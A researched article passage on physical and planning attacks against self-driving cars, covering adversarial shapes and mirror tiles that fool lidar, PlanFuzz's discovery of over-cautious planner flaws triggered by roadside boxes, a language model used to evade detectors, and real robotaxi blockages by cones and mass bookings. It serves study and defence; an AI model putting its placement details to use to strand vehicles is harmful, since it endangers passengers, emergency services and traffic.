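The researchers did not drive a real car with both sensors towards a full-size shaped cone. They also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, although a shape made for one pair of detectors still fooled another pair about 75% of the time. The best simple defence, smoothing the sensor data, cut the attack's success rate to 66%. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that the researchers informed 31 companies and that 19 said they were investigating.

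Several sensors are still better than one, because they make attacks harder and protect against ordinary faults such as glare. But they can all be wrong at once. Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* later described a single type of cheap object that attacks lidar, camera and radar together, and reported experiments on a real test vehicle.

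Newer attacks need less knowledge of how the detectors work internally. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise the description of a pedestrian-like figure until both a camera detector and a camera-lidar detector miss it. The model receives only the detectors' final outputs, such as confidence scores. However, the figure exists only as computer graphics added to recorded drives, and real lidar returns can differ a lot from simulated ones. An attacker would also need to query the target's detectors repeatedly, which a robotaxi on the street doesn't allow.

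### Ordinary mirrors

All of these objects need a computer to design them. A flat mirror from a shop can mislead lidar as it is, because lidar assumes that light travels in a straight line. When a pulse hits a mirror, bounces to a real object and returns the same way, the sensor measures

range = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

and places the object that far away in the original direction, behind the mirror. Each point comes from a real pulse that hit a real surface, so checks for foreign laser signals find nothing wrong.

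In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested mirror tiles costing about 60 dollars on a Kia Soul running Autoware, a self-driving software system. The mirrors could reflect the car back to its own sensors. The software classified the reflection as an unknown object with two tiles, a car with 65% confidence with four, and a car with 74% confidence with six. In autonomous mode at 8 km/h, the Kia stopped for the reflection, and the position of the mirrors determined whether it stopped early or abruptly in the middle of a turn.

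A mirror can also make an object disappear from a car's lidar map. Yahia and colleagues put one in front of a traffic cone, 4 metres from the car, and the map showed open road, with neither the cone nor the mirror. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but lidar would normally have detected the board. The car was stationary in the initial trials, and the team did not report a test in which it drove itself towards the hidden cone, so this part of the study shows a failure of perception and not a crash.

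The phantom car appears only in lidar data, and a camera pointed at the same spot would not show it. The detector in these tests used lidar alone, so a vehicle that checks its sensors against each other might not have stopped. Yahia and colleagues propose such a check but describe it only as a concept. They did test a thermal camera, which did not show the phantom car, though it would work less well in hot weather or with a dirty lens.

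*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a software defence that needs no extra sensor. The software looks for large flat surfaces and then for points that seem to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so such a point can't have come straight from a real object, and two reflections make it dimmer than its surroundings. On nine recordings of the real attack, the software removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 98.30% of all the points it removed came from the mirror. It takes 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, fast enough for a lidar that scans ten times a second.

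In simulation, every undefended car stopped for the phantom, and when another car was following, it rear-ended the first. With the defence, no car stopped or crashed in the original form of the attack. The defence covers only a single flat mirror that doesn't move, and it doesn't cover the more dangerous attack of hiding real objects.

### From test cars to driverless fleets

None of these experiments used a robotaxi in service. The tests on production cars recorded what appeared on a display, with a human driver who could see the real road. A robotaxi has no driver to overrule its perception, but it has more sensors and usually a detailed map made in advance. If the map includes a stop sign, hiding the sign from the cameras may have no effect. A map probably helps less against a false sign, because roadworks use temporary signs that no map includes. These studies don't measure how much either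 attack would affect Waymo's or Baidu's taxis.

Fooling a detector also doesn't always change how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three leading hiding attacks on a model of the whole driving system, including tracking, planning and control, and found design limitations that kept them from having strong effects. It then proposed an attack designed around the whole system, so this protection may not last. The simulations by Ma and colleagues show that the outcome can depend on how far away the car detects an object. Earlier false stop signs never made the simulated car stop, because it detected them too late, but the new pattern was visible from further away and made it stop in all ten runs.

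The evidence is stronger for false stops than for collisions with hidden objects. A real self-driving car running open-source software has braked at low speed for an object that wasn't there, and production cars have displayed road signs that didn't exist. All the collisions happened in simulators. A false stop is usually less dangerous than a collision, except when a lorry is close behind.

Perception fails in real fleets even without an attacker. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists reports of Waymo cars failing to detect chains and poles, and of Teslas braking for things that weren't there. A stranger could plausibly cause such errors on purpose, but these studies don't show anyone doing it to a robotaxi. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi has easier means, such as a cone or an empty box at the roadside.

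## Ordinary objects that make a vehicle stop

A self-driving car can detect everything around it correctly and still stop for no good reason, because behavioural planning can misjudge which objects matter.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that exploit such mistakes. They define semantic denial of service as changing a normal driving decision into an over-cautious one, so that the car fails at its task or does it much worse. The car may brake hard, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change needed to reach its destination.

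Wan and colleagues expected over-caution to be common in commercial planners, because a fatal crash can ruin a self-driving company while an unnecessary stop does it much less harm. They couldn't check this in commercial code, but they point to a video in which a Waymo car sat for 12 minutes near cones that didn't block the road, although its display showed the surroundings correctly.

### An attacker who obeys the traffic rules

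The attacker in this threat model can't tamper with the car, its software or its sensor signals, and can only add common things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car. Everything added must comply with traffic law and ordinary driving norms. The attacker might want to damage a rival company's service or hold up traffic.

A flaw fits the threat model only if the car should have kept driving. A box directly in front of the car or a cone in its lane doesn't count, because the car is right to stop for either.

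A box on the verge shouldn't stop the car, whoever left it there. The attacker's intentions therefore don't matter here, although they made the cone hard to fit into Howard and colleagues' definition of an attack.

### An empty lane that counts as blocked

Apollo, the open-source driving system from Baidu, checks whether the car has enough room in its lane. Version 5.0 does this in three steps:

1. It takes the left and right edges of the lane as the limits of the free space.
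2. It adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres to the near side of each stationary object. If the buffer reaches into the lane, the limit on that side moves inwards.
3. If the remaining width is less than the width of the car, which is 2.11 metres by default, it marks the lane as blocked.

The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. With a box just outside each edge of such a lane, the free width is

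2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres

This is less than 2.11 metres, so Apollo treats the lane as blocked although it is empty. On a road with only one lane, the car stops and doesn't start again. By stopping, it also breaks a rule against blocking the normal movement of traffic, which Wan and colleagues quote from a driver's handbook.

By the same arithmetic, this flaw is limited. One box leaves 2.3 metres, enough for the car. To stop the car, two boxes must stand within about 10 centimetres of the lane on average, and in a lane wider than 2.91 metres (2.11 + 0.8), boxes outside the lane cannot stop it. Autoware, the other open-source system in the study, has a buffer of 1.2 metres, and its version of the flaw affects roads up to 4.35 metres wide, including ordinary 3.6-metre highway lanes.

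Apollo's buffer has some justification. A 2.11-metre car centred in a 2.7-metre lane has only 30 centimetres to spare on each side, and a human driver might well slow down before passing between two boxes. But the driver would still pass, whereas Apollo required the same 40 centimetres at any speed. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a debugging tool that narrowed the search for this flaw from about 400,000 lines of code to 53, and attributes the flaw to the fixed buffer.

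### How PlanFuzz finds such flaws

Wan and colleagues built a fuzzer called PlanFuzz. A fuzzer runs a program on many automatically varied inputs and looks for failures. Most fuzzers look for crashes, which are easy to recognise. An unnecessary stop is harder to recognise because it looks the same from the outside as a necessary one.

**The planning invariant** is the rule that separates the two. It names a driving situation, sets limits on the objects around the car, and states what the car should keep doing as long as the objects stay within those limits. For following a lane, it amounts to

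if every object x satisfies C(x), the car must not stop

where the condition C depends on the type of object. Every corner of a stationary object has to be outside the lane. Another vehicle has to follow at a safe distance without going faster than the car, or keep to a different lane. A pedestrian has to be off the road and, if walking, must not be heading for the lane. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms and wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, several kinds of junction and parking.

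Most random positions near a road would break the invariant, so PlanFuzz adjusts the objects it generates. It starts from one moment in a recording of a normal simulated drive. It adds objects of random type, size and position, and moves any stationary object in the lane to the nearest permitted place. If a later change pushes a box into the lane from one side, PlanFuzz moves it to the other side, which preserves the direction of the change and keeps the layouts varied. Finally, it gives the moving objects speeds and paths.

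PlanFuzz feeds the true positions and sizes of these objects straight into the planner. No mistake in perception can therefore explain a stop.

**A distance measure** guides the search. PlanFuzz uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising layouts, alters and recombines their objects, and repeats. To choose the promising ones it needs a score, and the planner's output is a poor score because it only changes at the moment when the car stops. PlanFuzz therefore looks inside the program at the comparisons that lead to a stop. The example of the 2.7-metre lane shows why this helps:

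| Boxes at the lane edges | Free width | Free width minus car width | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 m | 0.59 m | Drive |
| One | 2.3 m | 0.19 m | Drive |
| Two | 1.9 m | −0.21 m | Stop |

The decision is the same in the first two rows, but the first box has already removed two-thirds of the spare width. A search that used only the decision would have no reason to keep that box. PlanFuzz keeps it, because the layout is now closer to a stop. Its full measure covers all the relevant comparisons:

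distance = the sum over comparisons of (steps in the program from the comparison to the stop) × (how far the comparison is from changing its result)

The second factor is at most 1 and shrinks as the two numbers in a comparison approach each other. A comparison gets a smaller weight if it affects the stop only indirectly.

PlanFuzz outputs a layout of objects that makes the planner break the invariant. The run ends when it finds one or after 100 generations without improvement. A developer then has to trace the cause, since PlanFuzz gives examples and doesn't map every position that would trigger the flaw. The developer must also mark the places in the code where the planner decides to stop, which took an author who knew the code less than an hour.

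### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, covering all eight situations for Apollo but only lane following for Autoware. The paper's introduction gives 11,912 starting cases, but its evaluation gives 28,789. The larger number is probably right, because the decisions in the paper's list of recordings add up to about 28,900. Either way, the starting cases are single moments from a few dozen short drives, so many of them must be nearly identical.

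PlanFuzz found nine flaws that were previously unknown, and seven of them can make the car stop permanently:

| Situation | System | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicle moving outside the lane | Emergency stop |
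| Changing lane | Apollo | Car following behind | No lane change; may never arrive |
| Passing an obstacle in the oncoming lane | Apollo | Stationary object in front of the obstacle | Permanent stop |
| Passing an obstacle in the oncoming lane | Apollo | Object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic light | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic light | Apollo | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
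| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |

Eight of the nine flaws come from over-cautious thresholds or rules, and some of the rules make sense in ordinary traffic. For example, Apollo may use the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry, but not to overtake a traffic jam. If it detects something in front of the lorry, it therefore treats the lorry as part of a queue and waits. A box in front of a lorry that is unloading is enough to make the car wait. The ninth flaw, in which an object off the road stops the car from using the oncoming lane, is probably an ordinary programming error that a patch could fix.

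Wan and colleagues checked the flaws by hand and found no false positives. Every reported stop therefore broke an invariant, but people could still disagree about the invariants. A careful driver might slow down for someone standing beside a crossing, in case that person steps out, but waiting there forever is much harder to defend.

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. It took 208 seconds with random sampling in place of the distance measure, and 165 seconds without the step that makes objects respect the invariant. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours, in ten attempts at each starting case. The comparison used only starting cases from which PlanFuzz had already found flaws. A developer testing an unfamiliar planner would take longer, because they would also have to try many cases that reveal no flaws.

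### From the planner to the whole car

A flaw in the planner might not matter if other parts of the system prevented or corrected the stop. Wan and colleagues therefore ran three of the attacks in a simulator on the complete systems, including perception and control, more than ten times in all.

In the first case, Autoware stopped the vehicle about 10 metres before two boxes well outside the lane. The vehicle was still there half an hour later, and a check of the code confirmed that it would never move.

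The second involved Apollo at a junction with stop signs on all sides, where drivers go in order of arrival. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that got there first and waits for them to leave. It counted anything within 5 metres of a lane's centre, although even a highway lane extends only 1.8 metres from its centre. Bicycles parked off the road therefore went on the list, and the car waited for them at an empty junction. Apollo has time limits that should end such a wait, but the car kept waiting.

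In the third attack, Apollo did not move into an empty lane because another car was following closely behind it in its current lane. Apollo would then have to find a new route, and the other car could follow it there too. Unlike an attack that uses a box, this one needs a driver to keep following Apollo.

In the one test with a real car, the researchers marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a Lincoln along the lane by hand while recording its lidar data. In every frame of the recording, Autoware detected both objects correctly but still decided to stop. This is good evidence that the software can make the wrong decision even when its perception is correct. Because a person was driving, though, the test doesn't show a real car getting stuck.

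### Testing without the code or the rules

PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial robotaxi. That gives the robotaxi little protection, since an attacker needs only one arrangement of objects that makes the car stop and could find it by watching where cars get stuck.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Adversaries*, moved bins, benches, trees and similar objects around simulated streets, following official guidelines for their placement. Their tool needed only the driving system's reported perception and movement data, not its code. It made Apollo break 15 of the 24 traffic laws they could test, mostly because the car hesitated or failed to proceed.

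However, those failures began in perception. In one case, an arrangement of bins overloaded the perception system and Apollo misclassified a red light as green, which is far more dangerous than an unnecessary stop. The study supports the claim that ordinary objects can stop a car, but it doesn't isolate failures in planning as PlanFuzz does.

PlanFuzz also relies on people to write the invariants, so it can't find a kind of over-caution that nobody thought of. *Decictor* (2024) avoids some of this work by making a small change to the surroundings that leaves the best path unchanged, then checking whether the car still takes that path.

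A planner that passes difficult tests may still fail easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) checked eight open driving systems for rationality and determinacy. Rationality means that a system that passes a critical test also passes less critical ones. Determinacy means that a system that can complete a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties. A car that squeezes through a narrow gap might therefore stop at a wider one, so testers can't assume that the easy cases are safe to skip.

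### Apollo again in 2026

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule on Apollo 7.0. A test fails if the car stands still for longer than a set time without a good reason, such as parking. This rule doesn't require a list of harmless objects, but it makes fault harder to assign, because the car may be stuck behind a real obstacle.

A set of 20,635 simulated tests found 520 hazardous behaviours, which were traced to 15 causes. Five of the causes led only to the vehicle standing still, and they account for 156 of the 520 cases (30%). Several others led to a mix of standing still and either collisions or failure to reach the destination.

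Two of the causes resemble those that PlanFuzz found:

- **A stop sign that never lets go.** Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and removes the wall once the car may proceed. If Apollo recalculated the route just after the car's front had crossed the stop line, it no longer treated the situation as a stop sign. The wall stayed, because only the stop-sign procedure can remove it.
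- **A stationary car near a junction.** Apollo forbids lane changes near junctions, so it waited behind the other car. Its documentation describes a way out after a long wait, but the code doesn't contain one.

In one test, a fixed limit in Apollo also kept the car from ever reaching its destination lane. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the centres of neighbouring lanes were at most 3.80 metres apart, and on the map these were 3.88 metres apart.

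Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and the failures disappeared with no side effects that they could see. They were looking for faults, not attacks, and each test had only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction. Still, an attacker could arrange some of these situations. Stopping a car near a junction takes no special skill, although it falls outside Wan and colleagues' threat model because the stopped car really is in the way.

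### Planners that learn to drive

In 2022, Wan and colleagues described learned planners as experimental and designed PlanFuzz for hand-programmed ones. Since then, much research has moved to end-to-end driving, where a system learns to turn sensor data into a path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many of these systems still have separate parts, but developers train the parts together to optimise the final driving behaviour.

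A learned planner has no line of code that sets a buffer to 0.4 metres, so it avoids Apollo's particular flaw, but it may have learned a worse one. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) examined a planner that learned by imitating a programmed driver in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They gave it the exact position of every object, so that perception couldn't be at fault, and then rearranged a roadworks scene. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if its own lane contained them. It also changed its path for roadworks beside the road. When they removed the cones but left the rest of the roadworks in its lane, it planned to drive straight into the roadworks.

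The planner had apparently learned to react to cones without checking whether its path was blocked. In training, cones and blocked paths had always appeared together. An attacker could exploit this by placing a cone where it blocks nothing, but would have to find the right place by trial and error, because the planner's response to cones isn't written as a rule in the code.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned planners on 100 pairs of simulated routes. The routes in each pair differ in only one way. In some pairs the difference, such as a cone in the next lane or a crowd on the pavement, shouldn't affect the driving at all. These pairs work much like planning invariants.

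The planners handled these objects better than any other kind of change. A closer look at the four strongest planners found that two drove about 10% slower on average and two kept their speed. One of the slower two, PlanT 2.0, also swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way. Over-caution was therefore a small problem compared with failing to stop, which the planners often did when lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. One planner correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. Every planner failed when a wall, usually one with a picture of a road on it, blocked the road.

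This is weak evidence that learned planners resist semantic denial of service. The test scenes were fixed, whereas PlanFuzz searches for the worst arrangement, so a planner that drives past harmless cones in the test scenes may still stop for cones placed differently. The results also come from research models in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to real roads. Training such a planner to stop reliably for blocked roads could also make it stop more often when nothing is in the way.

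Learned planners sometimes get stuck. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) describes one that slowed down at an obstacle and never drove on. With a new pretraining method, the planner got past a parked obstacle and an accident, but not through a third scene, where another car pulled out of a parking space. The test included only one run of each route. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a different deadlock in a planner that learned by practising against copies of itself. The planner pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic. Both cars braked, and neither made way for the other. Human drivers usually settle this with a wave or by reversing a few metres.

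In these cases, the vehicles failed to get around real obstacles rather than stopping on an empty road. Learned systems can also be attacked deliberately, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) lists "action-freezing" among the known attacks on models that turn images and language into actions.

Wan and colleagues suggested that PlanFuzz could be adapted to learned planners. Its distance measure would no longer work, since a learned planner has no written comparisons to read, but it could be replaced by the gradient, which shows how much a small shift in each object would change the planner's output. Attackers who design stickers for road signs already use the gradient in the same way. The invariants could stay the same because they describe the road and the objects on it and don't depend on how the planner works.

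## Blocking robotaxis on real streets

PlanFuzz searches for arrangements of objects that would stop a planner. On public streets, people have stopped commercial robotaxis with much less effort, mostly with cones. But a power failure that was not an attack stopped far more cars than any attacker has.

| Case | What held the cars | Deliberate? | Scale | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
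| San Francisco, summer 2023 | Cones on hoods | Yes | Unknown | Until someone removed the cone | Unknown |
| San Francisco, 2025 | The booking system | Yes | About 50 bookings | About 10 minutes | 5 dollars per booking, paid by the pranksters |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights | No | Over 1,500 stops | At least 2 minutes each | More than 60 cars moved by hand or towed |
| San Francisco, July 4, 2026 | Crowds and a traffic jam | No | Dozens of cars | Hours for some | Several tows |
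| Denver, from September 2026 | A man's car and cones | Yes | About 30 episodes | Not reported | About 2,000 dollars for cleaning |

### Cones on the hood

In the summer of 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The group opposed an expansion of robotaxi service, which the state regulator was about to vote on. A car with a cone on its hood stayed where it was until someone removed the cone.

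Tangermann attributes this to the cone obstructing the car's cameras. The Denver cones work differently because they stand on the road. A car can't steer around a cone it is carrying, and remote staff can't lift it off. But any passer-by can remove it in a second, so the delay depended mostly on whether someone nearby wanted to help.

There seem to be no reliable figures for how many cars the activists stopped or what it cost the companies. Robotaxis also stopped on their own. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, city officials documented dozens of unexpected stops that held up traffic in the months before the regulator approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023.

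The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) counted just over 672,000 miles of driverless passenger service in the state from June to August 2023. Waymo's national fleet now drives that far in little more than a day.

### A mass booking

In October 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for pranks, posted an account of what he called the first "DDoS" of Waymo. A DDoS, or distributed denial of service, is an attack in which many computers send requests to one service at the same time. By his account, about 50 people went to a long dead-end street and each ordered a car, but nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each customer a $5 no-show fee. It then stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning.

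If everyone paid the fee, the prank cost about 250 dollars. These details come from the organiser, who may have exaggerated them to make a better story.

The cars' perception and planning worked correctly, since each car drove to a customer and waited as its designers intended. The prank was therefore an ordinary denial of service, not a semantic one. People have always been able to send taxis to a false address, but a human driver who saw dozens of empty taxis heading into a dead end would probably have turned round.

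### San Francisco without traffic lights

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car can also ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. The operator sends the car a signal about the safest action but doesn't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many cars asked at once that evening, and Waymo said the requests overwhelmed its ability to respond (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The company eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

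KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were unable to move for two minutes or more. Waymo had only about 3,000 vehicles nationwide at the time, so the figure may count some cars more than once. Waymo said that its cars crossed 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out without incident. The software could therefore usually handle such junctions, and much of the standstill came from cars waiting for permission to cross them.

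Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That is plausible, since the blackout would have slowed traffic even without robotaxis, and it also forced the city's rail services to cut back. But it doesn't explain why the robotaxis stopped when human drivers kept going. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News.

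The fire was an accident, but an attacker could cause a smaller disruption without blacking out a third of a city. Anything that triggers help requests from many cars at the same time occupies the same staff.

### When requests outnumber staff

Waymo had 70 remote operators for those 3,000 vehicles in March 2026, according to KQED, or one for every 43 cars. If the 70 work in shifts, each of them covers even more. This can be enough on a normal day because cars seldom need help and rarely need it at the same moment. The number of people required is

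staff needed = requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes two minutes. The fleet then sends 25 requests a minute and keeps 50 operators busy, so 70 are enough.

Now suppose that 600 cars are in a blackout and that each sends a request for help after every ten minutes of driving. That makes 60 requests a minute, which take 120 operators to answer. Even if all 70 operators stop helping cars in the rest of the country, they can answer only 35 requests a minute, so a queue forms.

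The queue eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. This happens when 350 cars are moving, since they send the 35 requests a minute that the staff can answer. The other 250 are stuck at any given moment, each for about 7 minutes (250 / 35). With 120 operators, each stop would last 2 minutes.

Real conditions are probably worse than this, because stuck cars get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. They may respond first to the car at the back of a line, which still can't move.

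Six hundred human drivers at the same dark traffic lights would need no operators. Cars that run the same software tend to hesitate in the same situations, so even minor uncertainty at a junction can lead many of them to request help at once and leave a whole city short of operators.

Hiring operators in proportion to the fleet wouldn't solve this. If a company had five times as many cars and operators, and the same share of cars stopped, each car would wait as long as before. But if the extra cars served the same city, five times as many cars would be stopped in its streets.

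The blackout also left one of the city's emergency dispatchers on hold for 53 minutes on the phone line that Waymo provides for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires a person to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

Some cars needed in-person help. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that emergency workers had to move two cars. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, gives a total of at least 63.

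### The July 4 gridlock

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to the northern edge of San Francisco to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, and traffic jammed the roads leading away from the show.

*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that dozens of Waymo's cars were stranded. *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (KQED, 2026) reported that more than 30 of them blocked a parking area for hours. Another line of Waymo cars blocked a connecting road in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge.

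Some cars ran out of charge while they idled and had to wait for a tow. A queue can therefore worsen the traffic jam, because remote advice may free a car that has waited ten minutes but can't move one with an empty battery, and the tow truck has to get through the same jam.

Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, though, and nobody has shown that the loss of phone service stopped the cars that night.

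It is unclear how much the robotaxis contributed to the gridlock. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes an email from Uber to the city's supervisors. By Uber's measurements, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 pm, twice as bad as on the day of a busy air show the previous October. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure measures how slow traffic was, not what caused it. San Francisco's transport agency said that the system couldn't handle so many people. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

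The gridlock was an accident, and few attackers could assemble a crowd of that size. But organisers announce large events in advance, so an attacker could wait for a day when the roads are full and staff are busy. Blocking one narrow exit would then do much more damage than on an ordinary evening.

### Denver's cones and eggs

In the Denver case, unlike the other four, one person has repeatedly stopped robotaxis over several months. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a news report based on the police file. The man stops his Toyota in front of a Waymo, takes cones from his trunk and places them around the Waymo. He throws eggs at it, sometimes from inside his Toyota, and then drives away.

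He therefore uses two obstacles. His Toyota stops the robotaxi, as it would stop any car, and the cones keep it there.

Waymo has counted at least 30 egg attacks since it started service in Denver in September. The accounts don't make clear how many involved cones or how long the cars were stuck.

Tangermann puts the total cost of the incidents at roughly 2,000 dollars, whereas Stumpf reports that Waymo paid up to 2,000 dollars to clean the cars. If that sum covers all 30 attacks, the average is about 67 dollars each. Waymo also lost fares while the cars were out of service, but the attacks caused no permanent damage. Prosecutors have so far declined to charge anyone.

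The man's motive is unknown. His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, which competes with Waymo, so some people have speculated that he resents driverless taxis. He has kept blocking them even though Waymo's cameras have recorded him and his car. The risk of being filmed may deter casual pranksters more than someone with a grievance.

### Passengers, ambulances and traffic behind

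It isn't always safe for a passenger to get out of a blocked robotaxi. In May 2026, two men attacked a Waymo car in San Francisco late at night with a passenger, Sherman Watson, in the front seat. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the car didn't move for about ten minutes while the attackers shattered the windscreen. Watson couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger.

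The article doesn't say what kept the car from moving, but someone standing in front of it would have been enough, because robotaxis are designed not to drive at people. No object is needed to block one. A human driver would also try not to hit anyone, but could reverse, edge forward or sound the horn. In this case, the design that protected the attackers from being hit left the passenger exposed to them.

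During the blackout, at least three of Waymo's cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, according to SFCTA. One of those fires, at a substation, had caused the blackout. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a city supervisor describing fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

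Firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car, but they can't always reach the company by phone, and its remote operators can't always move the car. The firefighters then have to move it themselves, which takes them away from the emergency.

The same thing has happened without a blackout. On 1 March 2026, a day before San Francisco's hearing on the December failure, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. None of these accounts covers whether the delays harmed a patient, but a 40-minute delay could easily be fatal.

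Far more often, a stopped robotaxi holds up traffic. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman stuck behind two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light for 50 minutes. She sat through ten green lights before calling the emergency number. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that one resident sat in traffic for two hours that day, and that people got out of their cars to yell at the empty vehicles. KQED quotes a letter from San Francisco's mayor that describes shuttle buses trapped in the same gridlock.

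These delays can be much larger than the delay to the robotaxi's own passenger. Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger stops for 10 minutes and blocks a bus carrying 40 people. The passenger loses 10 minutes, while the people on the bus lose a total of 400. An attacker who wants to disrupt a street may therefore not care whether the robotaxi is empty.

### How often it happens

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by early December 2026. The company says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, the blockages known so far probably do much less harm than the crashes the cars avoid would have done. But crash statistics don't include the harm from an ambulance arriving late, or the harm someone could do by stopping cars on purpose.

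Averages over the whole fleet also understate the attack rate in places where attacks are concentrated. The fleet drove 4 million miles a week, or about 48 million miles in the first 12 weeks of the Denver service. The 30 attacks in that time average one every 1.6 million miles. But they all happened in and around Denver, where Waymo's cars drove only a small part of those miles, so the local rate was far higher.

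Even a very bad evening might not show up in quarterly figures. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* compiles the data that Waymo submits to California's regulator. In the last quarter of 2025, which included the blackout, customers requested 3.9 million trips and Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, slightly more than in the quarter before. Complaints fell by 2, to 13 per 100,000 trips.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that tried to count incidents using government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. CNN documented hundreds. In some, the cars blocked emergency crews, but many had nothing to do with stopping, such as cars driving into flooded streets. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is true of the ones CNN found, but nobody outside the company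 knows how many others there were.

Waymo has often declined to release details of these incidents. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company cited trade secrets in refusing to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled in the blackout or when. The count of 1,500 came out later. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives wouldn't say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. The company also gave no number for the cars that failed on July 4, and it refused to give Watson the video of the attack on his car.

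Better data on stops would still not show what caused them. In a filing to the regulator, Waymo (2026) argued that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the remote help it received. It would be at least as hard to tell from the data alone whether a person caused the stop and whether they meant to.

Police records are incomplete too. Waymo counted at least 30 attacks in Denver, but its investigator reported only seven of them to the police.

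## Written words that machines take as orders

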